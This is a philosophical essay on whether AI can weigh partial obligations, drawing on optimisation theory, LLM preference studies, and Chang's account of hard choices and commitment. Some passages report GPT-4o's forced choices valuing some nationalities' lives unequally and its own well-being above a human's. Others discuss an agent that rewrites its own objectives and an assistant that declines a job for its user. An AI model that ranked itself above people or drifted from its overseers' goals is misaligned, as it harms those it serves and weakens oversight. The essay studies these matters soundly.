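Other methods keep the scores separate. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. All three of the mother's options meet this condition, but an option scoring (3, 3) would not, because the compromise scores higher in both respects. The Pareto optimal options make up the Pareto front. Symons and Sanwoolu give the example of aircraft wings, where more lift often means more drag. Each design on the front makes a different trade-off, and none is best until someone decides how much drag the extra lift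 is worth.

They give two reasons why AI would still have a single scale despite such methods. Finding the whole Pareto front can take too much computing for a large neural network. And when developers train one network on several tasks at once, they typically add up the losses, which produces a single number again. Both points are fair, and the second matters more than they notice, because adding up losses is the method that misses compromises. But they also claim that optimisation is impossible when objectives have several dimensions, and the wing designers in their own example seem to do it.

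In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward given as a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, perhaps one for the daughter and another for fairness. Some of these algorithms learn a separate way of acting for each trade-off and let a person choose between them afterwards. Others apply a rule to the list, such as judging each option by the lower of its two scores. Peter Vamplew and colleagues defended the approach in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). It is hard to apply to a model as large as a chatbot, and many of the algorithms still turn the list into one number at some stage, but the approach exists and required no new mathematics.

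The mother still has to choose one option from the Pareto front, but she can do so without a total score. She might first reject any option that scores below 3 for fairness, and then take whichever of the rest is best for her daughter, which here is the compromise.

People who work on AI safety have often said that agents need to act as if they maximise expected utility (the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probability). They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any other agent is liable to pursue strategies worse than others it could have followed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorem exists. An agent that has no ranking between two options can avoid such strategies with a simple rule, such as never accepting anything worse than an offer it has already turned down.

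Language models sometimes choose compromises. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models could pick either side of a dilemma, a compromise, or a reframed solution. Every model picked compromises or reframed solutions more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. When the prompt mentioned only ethics, several models chose compromises less often and reframed solutions more often. If the models were using a single scale of value, that scale changed with the wording of the prompt.

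### From the training score to the answer

Symons and Sanwoolu's argument also has to infer how a model judges from how it is trained. A student whose examiner marks her philosophy essays out of 100 may change how she writes to raise her marks, and still write an excellent essay on why friendship and justice have no common measure. The analogy is imperfect, because the student had values before she enrolled, whereas a language model has only its training. But it shows that learning from a single score does not have to result in judging by a single scale of value.

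In the first stage of training, the number is the loss, which measures how much probability the model gave to the words in the training text. When a novel describes a mother taking lunch to her daughter, the loss doesn't measure the value of the daughter or of fairness. A model that can continue both William Godwin's case for saving the archbishop and a devoted mother's letter to her child will have a lower loss than a model that can continue only one. If anything, this encourages a model to learn several ways of evaluating things.

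The later stage of training gives Symons and Sanwoolu's argument more support. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and it gives each answer one score. If raters preferred "feed your daughter" to "share it out", the first answer tends to score higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers like it. But the chatbot doesn't have to use the score when it later talks to a mother, and it may have learned to give the preferred answers in many different ways.

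A language model does attach a number to each option in one case, when it must answer with a single token. It computes a raw score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this method of choosing is mathematically identical to Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, a standard model in economics. If "A" scores one point more than "B", and there are no other answers, the language model picks "A" about 73% of the time.

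Researchers can always derive a utility for each option in a single question, but an option's utility may change when the alternative changes. A model could therefore prefer keeping the lunch to sharing it, sharing it to throwing it away, and throwing it away to keeping it. No single scale could produce that pattern. Researchers have to test whether a model's answers to many questions fit on one scale.

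### Do the choices fit one number?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose the outcome they preferred from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". They generally put each question to a model ten times and swapped the order of the options, because many models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

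To these choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome x as varying around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one list of averages accounts for most of the choices.

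The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted values from the models' internal activity, and the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence across a wider range of models, using choices between realistic tasks.

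These results support Symons and Sanwoolu's conclusion better than their argument for it. The weaker models were also trained to minimise a single number, but their preferences were less coherent. If one training score were enough to produce one scale of value, the weaker models should have had one too. The scales that emerged were also far from neutral, which shows that a single utility function can express partiality, though here of an ugly kind. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

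Critics doubt that the choices reveal a scale at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that, in a test with the same set of countries, GPT-4o consistently valued lives from every country equally when it could give a neutral answer. A hierarchy appeared only when the format forced it to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers 24 models that could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. They gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

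Indifference alone would not produce a hierarchy. If a model had no preference and always answered "A", each option would be chosen half the time once the experimenters swapped the order. So the forced choices probably pick up some real tilt in GPT-4o. It is less clear that this tilt is its view of what lives are worth, since GPT-4o rejects that view when the format allows it to. "It depends" is often the right answer to a question about what someone owes her family, and a method that forbids that answer will make any adviser appear to have a fixed scale of values.

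Other researchers find that one ranking doesn't fit even the forced choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models pairs of people from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit somebody. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. On these dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of almost five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B and one in Gemma 4 31B.

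Under their strict general test, an AI that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. An AI with a single ranking can fail this test if some options are noisier than others, which the model in *Utility Engineering* allows. Suppose x, y and z have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and only the value of x varies widely. Then y may beat z almost every time while x beats z only three times in four, even though there is one ranking. Cases like the athlete's are better evidence, because no single list of averages can produce a cycle of majority choices, however noisy the options are.

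However, a model's answers can fit several rankings without reflecting several kinds of value. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two cities has more people, and describing most models' answers again took more than one ranking. Some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third in population among the American cities on the list. Those rankings reflect confusion, and some of the models' moral inconsistency may as well.

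In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models read a person's description of their preferences and estimate what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. This is the most relevant result for advisers because the models had to judge what somebody else would want. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another with the same listed price. It should also estimate that a $50 price change would make the person indifferent between them. The models' answers to these two kinds of question were often far apart, and averaging over repeated questions did not remove the disagreement. No single utility function could reproduce their answers. It would be surprising if these models were more consistent about what a mother owes, since loyalty is harder to put on a scale than money.

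A utility scale that fits a model's choices well may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Models did write worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, so consequences could affect their work, but the scale that predicted their choices did not seem to.

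Together, the experiments suggest that some models' forced choices fit one scale fairly well and others' do not, and that the fit also depends on how researchers ask the questions. If gradient descent guaranteed a single scale, the results would be much more uniform.

### Human brains and a common currency

Symons and Sanwoolu contrast AI with people, so it also matters whether people compare things on one scale. Neuroscientists have looked for a "common currency", a signal the brain uses to compare goods as different as food and money. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies in *The root of all value* (2012) and concluded that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracks the value of different rewards on a common scale. Mazeika and colleagues compare the values they found inside language models to signals other researchers have recorded in animals.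 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), however, argue that the brain may make choices without computing such values anywhere.

Most of this research concerns snacks, juice and small sums of money, and nobody has found neurons that weigh a daughter's interests against fairness. But even if Levy and Glimcher are right and their finding extends to moral choices, the man with the cat would still have to decide how much the promise, the animal and the evening out each mattered. A single signal in his brain would not show that he recognised only one kind of value, and the same must then be true of a single signal in a chatbot.

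People's choices also look fairly orderly to an observer. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's preferences sometimes form cycles, but mostly when the options are close in value, and that gross violations of consistency are rare once researchers allow for noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgements also shift with the order and phrasing of questions, and that nobody has settled whether language models are more affected by this. An experimenter who gave the mother 500 forced choices could probably fit a utility function to her answers, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that she couldn't tell love from fairness.

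### A better version of the argument

Symons and Sanwoolu could drop the claim about one scale and ask instead who sets the weights. The mother's w had to come from outside the sum. Symons and Sanwoolu hold that when a person favours one kind of value over another, her decision reflects her understanding of what is meaningful. She may also reconsider, if she notices that she has put her daughter first all year at other children's expense, and decide to do it less. A chatbot's weights come from developers and raters, who set them by scoring some answers above others. On this version of the argument, the number of scales the chatbot has doesn't matter, because none of the weights are its own.

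This is a stronger argument, and it comes close to what the philosopher Ruth Chang says about commitment. But it isn't decisive as it stands. The mother did not choose her upbringing either, and it shaped how much her family matters to her. A chatbot can change its recommendation during a conversation if a user shows that it has neglected the other children. But its parameters stay the same, so it normally goes back to the old weighting in the next conversation, whereas the mother's resolution may last.

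The revised argument also applies more to parties than to advisers. The girl's aunt, as an adviser, has no business deciding how much the girl should matter to her mother. The aunt needs to understand what the mother cares about and notice if the mother is being unfair to other people, and she can do both without having chosen any weights for herself. Parentbot is a party, because it is supposed to do the favouring. But if its weights are the obstacle, Symons and Sanwoolu have to explain what would make weights its own, and optimisation theory will not help them do that.

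### Is the limit epistemic?

Symons and Sanwoolu call the single scale an epistemic limitation, but they trace it to the mathematics of optimisation rather than to anything an AI fails to know. They say that overcoming it would require "radical changes to the mathematical foundations of machine learning". If so, telling Parentbot more about its child or training it on more examples of good parents would not help. The limit would come from the kind of system Parentbot is, which would make it a second ontological limitation.

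Elsewhere they make the more modest claim that AI cannot weigh different kinds of value "as currently constituted". That describes a limit of design, which developers might remove with a different objective function or a method that keeps several scores separate. The evidence fits this claim better, because models trained in broadly similar ways differ widely in how well a single scale describes their choices. It is reasonable to call the limit "epistemic" in that it would affect the system's judgements. But the word suggests that the remedy is more knowledge, whereas a chatbot that had learned to add up scores and ignore compromises would need a different way of combining the scores.

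## Hard choices and the power to commit

A single scale can give extra weight to a daughter or a promise, but it must either rank one option above another or rank them equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal. If she is right, some judgements about personal obligation will not fit on any scale, whatever weights it uses.

Suppose Marta is a nurse whose father has Parkinson's disease. A relief agency offers her a year's post in a field hospital abroad. Her father could manage with paid carers, though he would be lonely, and the hospital could find another nurse, though a less experienced one. Marta knows all this, and after weeks of thought she judges neither option better. (Jean-Paul Sartre described a similar case, a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother.) Perhaps the two options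 are simply equal. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang tests that idea with what she calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose the agency offers extra supplies, so that Marta could treat a few more patients. The argument then runs:

1. Staying is neither better nor worse than going.
2. Going with the extra supplies is better than going without them.
3. Going with the extra supplies is still not better than staying.
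4. If staying and going were equal, anything better than going would also be better than staying. Step 3 rules that out, so they are not equal.

No set of numbers can reproduce these judgements. If staying and going get the same number, the improved post ranks above staying, and if they get different numbers, one of them is better than the other.

On Chang's view, Marta's options can still be compared. Staying is clearly better than taking a post so badly organised that she would spend the year with nothing to do, and taking a post in which she would stop an epidemic is clearly better than staying. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), describe Chang's own example, which compares Michelangelo with Mozart and with a hopeless composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a sculptor can be compared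 with a composer, even if neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is more creative than the other.

Chang calls options like Marta's "on a par". They differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either one. They are very different in kind but in the same range of value overall, like two essays that both deserve a B, one original but undeveloped and the other solid but unadventurous.

### Vagueness and ignorance

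Some philosophers accept Marta's judgements but explain them without a fourth relation. John Broome would line up possible relief posts from the useless to the heroic. For those in the middle, it is indeterminate whether the post is better than staying, and it may remain so after a small improvement. Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately. People can settle whether a borderline vehicle is a bus by simply deciding to call it one, but Marta cannot settle what to do about her father that way.

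Chang adds in *Human in the Loop!* that nothing about indeterminate options themselves makes it wrong to flip a coin between them, whereas a coin is never a proper way to settle a hard choice. This is persuasive in Marta's case, since her father might well be hurt to learn that she had tossed a coin. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and that choice can pass the small-improvement test too. The problem with Marta's coin toss may be that so much is at stake for her father, and someone who thinks her choice is merely vague can give the same explanation.

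Another possibility is that one option really is better and Marta can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. You are the authority on which tastes better to you right now, yet you may find neither tastier, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. So not every hard choice comes from missing information. This argument is harder to extend to Marta, who isn't the authority on what she owes her father and could be mistaken about it. Chang thinks Marta can still be certain enough, for practical purposes, that neither option is better.

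The dispute affects what a good adviser should do. If Marta doesn't know which option is better, a system that knows more than she does about Parkinson's disease, field hospitals or ethics might find the right answer, and it should keep looking. If her options are on a par, there is no better option to find.

### Creating a reason

Chang thinks Marta can still choose for a reason. Chang calls her father's loneliness and the patients' injuries given reasons, because they don't depend on Marta's will. When given reasons are on a par, Chang argues, a person can create a new reason by committing herself. If Marta commits herself to meeting her father's need for company, she has a new reason to stay, and staying may then be what she has most reason to do.

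She might instead stay because she never got round to answering the agency. Chang calls this drifting and doesn't think it irrational, since Marta's reasons didn't favour going. But if another agency offers a slightly better post in the spring, Marta will face the same hard choice again, whereas committing herself would have given her a reason to refuse.

Chang's standard example of commitment is love. Someone may have several possible partners who are on a par, and by committing to one, she gives herself new reasons to build a life with him. Many personal obligations, including those of spouses and adoptive parents, seem to begin this way. If Chang is right, a judge of such obligations has to know what people have committed to as well as what would do the most good.

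But a commitment in Chang's sense is a weak foundation for an obligation. It is a private act that nobody else has to accept, and Marta can undo it as soon as she no longer stands behind it, so her father could hardly rely on it. Chang distinguishes commitments from promises, which someone else must accept and which bind people through a general principle that promises give reasons. Chang notes that committed people often go on to make promises, for example by marrying. So a commitment may start an obligation that promises and other people's reliance then keep in force. Not all obligations start with a commitment, though. Marta didn't choose her father, and she would owe him something even if she had never committed herself to him.

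Laitinen and Sahlgren also object that people use their power to create reasons even when their options are not on a par. People promise to do things they already had enough reason to do, and sometimes things they would otherwise have had enough reason not to do. The same seems true of some commitments, since most new parents commit themselves to a child they already had enough reason to look after.

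### Predicting Marta's commitment

Suppose an AI assistant has ten years of Marta's messages and can predict very reliably that she would commit herself to her father, so it declines the post for her. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that even a perfect prediction can't replace a commitment, because the new reason exists only if the person actually commits herself. Similarly, correctly predicting that Marta would marry Tom if he asked doesn't make them married.

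Chang imagines a hiring program that compares Arun, who is highly productive, with Bing, who is creative and good in a team, and finds them on a par. Suppose the hiring committee falsely tells the program that the committee has committed itself to productivity. The program then gives productivity more weight in this and later choices, which leads to mistakes. It ranks Charlie above Delicia because he is slightly more productive, although the choice is hard by the committee's real values. It also flags a choice between Ebo and Frances as hard, although the committee would clearly prefer Ebo. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly recorded Marta as committed might turn down every later offer without telling her.

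But no other person can make Marta's commitment for her either, not even her sister, who may predict it just as well. As with the aunt and the school lunch, the limit comes from whose commitment it is, so it doesn't show that machines make bad advisers. An adviser can recognise that Marta's choice is hard, explain the reasons for each option, and leave the choice to her.

### Passing hard choices to people

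Chang would build that restraint into machines. She says a typical system can tell users to choose one option, choose the other, or flip a coin. Her draft adds a fourth output, that the choice is hard, after which people take over. With Arun and Bing, the committee would meet and might commit to productivity. The program would then increase the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, while keeping its existing rankings of everyone else. If the committee merely drifted towards Arun, the program would record the choice but continue to treat the pair as hard.

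Chang also wants separate small systems for different kinds of decision, because the qualities that make a good factory manager differ from those that make a good philosophy professor. She accepts that pausing for human input would make such systems too slow for some uses, and she thinks AI is less suitable where hard choices are common. Hard choices are probably common in family life.

A one-year project led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, with a British government grant for AI safety, set out to build simplified versions. The logician Kit Fine is supplying mathematics that represents approximate differences in value between options instead of a value for each. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, an undated account of the project, one strand concerns recruitment and another is a prototype app for personal hard choices, based on large language models. Users describe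 a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, takes them through the values at stake and prompts them for commitments that could settle it. The account describes plans and prototypes but gives no test results. In a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang called her work "a very small part" of the problem of aligning AI with human values.

The app is close to what Marta needs, but Chang's own hiring example suggests a difficulty. If Marta is tired and taps a button saying she is committed to her father, the app may record a commitment she hasn't made. A friend could make the same mistake, but might correct it after noticing that she was still reading about jobs abroad.

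### Recognising a hard choice

Chang's proposal assumes that a machine can tell hard choices from easy ones. Bryce Goodman, whose work she cites, thinks parity puts a limit on AI that better engineering cannot remove. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he starts from the same fact about objective functions as Symons and Sanwoolu, that one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. He concludes that AI cannot resolve choices between options on a par.

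His argument has the same gap as theirs between training and judging. If engineers gave a program one point for each choice it correctly labelled "easy" or "hard", its training score would measure how accurately it labelled choices, not how much Marta's father matters compared with her patients.

Goodman has a better point about systems that learn people's values by watching what they choose. If Marta creates some of her reasons when she chooses, a system could not have learned them from her earlier choices. His main example is less convincing. Designers who want a fair hiring program must choose between several definitions of fairness, and mathematicians have shown that some of these generally cannot hold together. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the incompatibility shows only that designers have to give something up, and one definition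 might still be better for a particular job.

Wang describes two problems for AI agents that optimise. The *identification problem* is that current agents cannot tell a hard choice from a clear preference or a tie. The *resolution problem* is that even an agent that could identify a hard choice could settle it only by picking arbitrarily. An agent that adds up weighted scores will always find a winner or a tie. An agent that lists the Pareto front does no better, because the front can include options that nobody would find hard to choose between, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Looking for choices on which a model is evenly split doesn't help either, because the model may be unsure or indifferent.

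Wang grants that a chatbot can call a choice hard and explain why, but describes this as predicting text, not weighing options. Training a chatbot to label hard choices accurately is possible in theory, but Wang doubts it is feasible. If Marta goes abroad, her choice doesn't show whether she preferred to go, picked at random, or found the choice hard and then formed a preference. Asking people wouldn't help much, because few can reliably distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from their own uncertainty.

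The difference between labelling a choice and facing one may not matter much for an adviser, since Marta can use a correct label however the chatbot produced it. She could test the label with Chang's argument by describing a slightly better post and then a far better one. If the chatbot switched to "go" after the slight improvement, it would have treated her options as nearly equal. But passing wouldn't prove much, because a chatbot that was merely unsure might pass too.

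Wang also sketches a way for an agent to identify hard choices itself. The agent would use an "ensemble" of scoring models, each of which gives the objectives slightly different but permissible weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. Otherwise the choice is hard, even if one option scores highest in most of them. The table below uses invented numbers. The first model gives Marta's father a weight of 0.6 and the patients 0.4, and the second does the reverse.

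| Option | Good for her father | Good for patients | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Going | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Going with extra supplies | 3 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Going to stop an epidemic | 3 | 12 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

The two models rank staying and going differently, so the choice is hard. Both rank the post higher with the extra supplies, but the first still ranks staying above going, so the choice remains hard. If Marta would be going to stop the epidemic, both rank going above staying. The ensemble therefore reproduces the judgements in the small-improvement argument, although each model uses only one scale.

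Wang hasn't tested whether this would work in practice, but it shows that designers can program incomplete preferences, in which an agent neither ranks two options nor treats them as equal. It also eases a worry of Laitinen and Sahlgren's, who point out that two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. For example, going with extra supplies and going without them are each on a par with staying, but going with them is better than going without. They feared that a machine would need enormous amounts of data about pairs of options to learn this pattern, but in the table it follows from separate scores for each option.

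The ensemble's range of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6, still needs explaining. If every model gave Marta's father a weight of at least 0.55, they would all rank staying above going, and the choice would be easy. Whoever sets the range decides which choices count as hard, and needs to understand what Marta owes her father to set it well.

### Settling a hard choice

An agent that has identified a hard choice could hand it to a person, pick at random or try to settle it. Wang thinks handing it over is often impractical. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and a car that handed each of them to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Marta's decision is different, because she has weeks to make it and it was always hers to make. Human oversight works well when an AI advises someone like Marta, but less well when a machine acts on its own, such as a home-care robot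 whose two elderly owners both call for help at once. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that such a robot might treat both options as good enough and flip a coin.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that robots could commit themselves in hard choices as Chang says people do, because robots lack "normative powers", meaning the authority to create reasons or duties by an act of will, as people do when they make promises. Designers can't easily supply the commitment either. A robot programmed always to put family first doesn't recognise the choice as hard, and it may still face new hard choices when the alternative improves. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare the designers to someone trying to make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. The robot could stop and phone its user so that she could make the choice herself, but then it would no longer be fully autonomous.

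For Wang, settling a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without any new information. To do this, the agent has to change its own objectives. Some existing systems can modify their reward models, but Wang points out that people designed the procedures they use and that the changes serve those people's purposes.

We can imagine an agent that goes further. Suppose the ensemble deliberates about staying and going, then deletes the second model and keeps the first. It now prefers staying, and will continue to when a slightly better post comes up. The effects are very like those of Marta's commitment. One might object that the agent must have deleted the model either at random or by following a rule. If it deleted the model at random, it has only picked an option and remembered its choice. If it followed a rule, the rule already favoured staying, and perhaps the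 choice was never hard.

The same objection threatens Chang's account of people. She holds that reasons cannot guide a commitment, even when there are reasons for making it. If Marta's character explains why she committed to her father, her character seems to have the same role as the rule. If nothing explains it, her commitment looks like a coin toss. Chang would reply that Marta wills something to be a reason, which is neither following a rule nor tossing a coin. Chang believes machines cannot replace this power, but in her account of it she doesn't explain what a machine would have to lack to be without it.

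Whether people should build such an agent is a separate question. Wang warns that an AI able to revise its objectives might stop pursuing ours, and that its decisions would be harder to interpret. People might also want to keep some choices between values for themselves. But Wang also suggests that if we ever hold machines accountable for hard choices, they will have to settle those choices rather than just randomise. Most philosophers, though, seem to doubt that machines can be accountable at all.

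More information would help with Marta's choice if she is merely ignorant, but not if her options are on a par. The identification problem seems to be a limit of design, since even a crude ensemble gets the pattern right. The resolution problem is harder to classify. If commitment is only a lasting change in what an agent prefers, a different design could provide it. If it requires a will with the authority to create reasons, as Laitinen and Sahlgren think, the limit may come from the kind of thing a machine is. That would matter a great deal for Parentbot, which is supposed to be committed to a child, but much less for Marta's adviser, because Marta would have to make her own commitment even if the machine were able to make commitments.

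## The argument that moral judgement belongs to a particular person

Chang holds that nobody else can make Marta's commitment for her. Some philosophers claim more broadly that every moral decision belongs to the person who has to make it, even when one option is clearly better. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) defends this claim using the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita, and concludes that engineers cannot build ethics into a machine.

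In Sparrow's main case, "Life-support", Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a moral philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he has often put those close to him first. He left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, has to decide about his treatment. If Adam tells the doctors to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend reminds him of a new phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam installs the app, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

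Sparrow doesn't reveal what the app suggested, because he thinks Adam was foolish either way. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost, and Charles, whose car sometimes won't start, so he takes it to a garage a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow for not thinking harder. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly with the information they had. But if Adam comes to believe he made the wrong choice about his father, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, and it won't console him that the app was usually right.

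Sparrow uses these cases to defend two claims. The first is that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody could make Adam's decision for him in the same way. The second is that the force of moral advice, which Sparrow calls moral authority, depends partly on the adviser's life. Gaita observes that some people have something to say on a subject while others have nothing, even if they use the same words. A sentence that is profound when a person of great integrity says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel.

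Neither claim is about missing information. Even if the app knew exactly how long Zack would live and whether each transplant would work, Adam would still have to decide, and any remorse would still be his. The words on the tea towel are the same ones the person spoke.

Sparrow accepts that some moral answers are better than others. If they were all equally good, he points out, Adam would have nothing to struggle with. But he thinks moral reasoning can go wrong in ways that arithmetic can't. If Brian gets a sum wrong because he is tired, we can describe the mistake without mentioning his tiredness. According to Gaita, thinking sentimentally is itself a way of being wrong, rather than a separate cause of moral mistakes. This makes it harder to assess Adam's verdict apart from how he reached it, but still possible, since a sentimental son and a clear-headed one could both be right to tell the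 doctors to continue.

### Captain Vere's decision

The philosopher Peter Winch had already made a stronger claim than Gaita's in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965). He was criticising Henry Sidgwick's principle that if I judge an action to be right for me, I imply that it is right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are similar in the respects that matter.

Winch's example comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. On a British warship, an officer named Claggart falsely accuses Budd, a sailor, of mutiny. Budd stammers and cannot reply, so he hits Claggart and kills him. Captain Vere believes that Budd is innocent but sentences him to death, as the law of mutiny requires. *Values Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas, 1997) reports that Winch thought he could not have done what Vere did, but that in a sense Vere acted rightly from his own standpoint. Winch thought that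 in deciding what he ought to do, Vere found out something about himself, not what anyone in his position ought to do.

On Winch's view, two people could face the same facts, reach opposite verdicts and both be right. Sparrow thinks people in Adam's position may sometimes face different dilemmas because of who they are, but he denies that they are free to choose differently and be equally right. Winch's view would be a bigger problem for Adam's app, because an app that gave the same verdict to everyone facing the same facts would be wrong for some of them.

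Many philosophers reject Winch's view. Many moral realists would insist that either Vere or Winch must be mistaken, as *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) acknowledges in defending Winch. Others point out that Sidgwick's principle mentions people's natures as well as their circumstances, so it already allows different verdicts for people who differ in character. Reviewing such challenges in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021), Leo Zaibert concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives in a sense, but not in a way that should please its defenders much. One reason is that if enough of a person's character counts, no two cases may ever be alike.

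If Sidgwick's defenders are right, Vere's adviser would need to know a great deal about Vere. The adviser's problem would then be a lack of information after all, and a chatbot that had read someone's messages for years might know more of what it needs than most friends do. If Winch is right, there may be nothing for the adviser to know until Vere has decided.

Lilian Alweiss argues in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) that Winch's examples show only that people face dilemmas when moral theory fails to provide an answer. If she is right, we can learn little from his examples about cases with a clear answer, such as the school lunch.

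### Putting oneself in someone's place

Winch also wrote that when he thinks about other people's dilemmas, he often asks what he himself would think it right to do. Bernard Williams went further and claimed that telling someone what they should do always amounts to saying "if I were you". If Williams is right, this is a problem for a machine adviser, which has no life of its own from which to imagine being in Adam's position.

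Cockburn (2026), in *The Interchanges to Which Our Moral Utterances Belong*, doubts that we judge other people's decisions this way. If I imagine myself as Vere, I have to decide how much of myself to take with me. If I take nothing, I will do what Vere does. If I take my whole life and character, I may no longer be in his situation. To choose sensibly between these extremes, I must already have some idea of what is morally important about his situation, so my judgement can't rest on the imagining. Cockburn isn't writing about AI, but his argument removes one reason for thinking an adviser needs a life of its own. A machine would still need to see what was important about Adam's situation.

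Cockburn does think a speaker's relation to the decision matters. He takes an example from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg about Admiral Horthy, the regent of Hungary, who declared an armistice with the Allies in 1944. The Germans kidnapped his son and threatened to kill him, and Horthy cancelled the armistice. He had already lost another son in the war, and the armistice might not have held, because many Hungarian officers supported the Nazis. We can still argue about whether he should have put his people's suffering above his son's life. But according to Cockburn, we aren't having the discussion that Horthy had with his advisers, because they were trying to settle what he would do. A chatbot that talks to Adam while his father is in intensive care is more like Horthy's advisers in this respect, since Adam may act on what it tells him.

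In *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, Hertzberg finds a more general view in Winch's work. He suggests that to regard someone as making a judgement is to take her words as expressing a certain kind of engagement with a situation. If Adam's app isn't engaged with anything, its reply is not a judgement in this sense, though Adam could still ask whether the reply is true.

### One thought too many

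Williams raised a different problem for impartial moral theories in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of two people who are drowning, and one of them is his wife. Some philosophers would look for a principle that permits him to choose her. But if the man thinks that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

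If Williams is right, a good spouse or friend sometimes acts without weighing anything, and a husband who stopped to weigh his obligation to his drowning wife against fairness would be a worse husband for it. This complicates Symons and Sanwoolu's objection that AI cannot weigh special obligations against fairness.

The usual reply distinguishes what the husband thinks while he is rescuing his wife from what he would accept on reflection. He may dive in without considering any principle and still be someone who would not have drowned a third person to reach her. His sense of what is permissible limits what he does, although he isn't thinking about it. Susan Wolf has objected that a loving husband might not want moral permission even on reflection.

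Some partial decisions, unlike the drowning, call for weighing. Horthy had to think about Hungary as well as his son, and Adam has to think about the three people who need organs. It would be strange to say that either had one thought too many. Williams shows that a good partial agent has to recognise which situations call for weighing, and this may be harder than the weighing.

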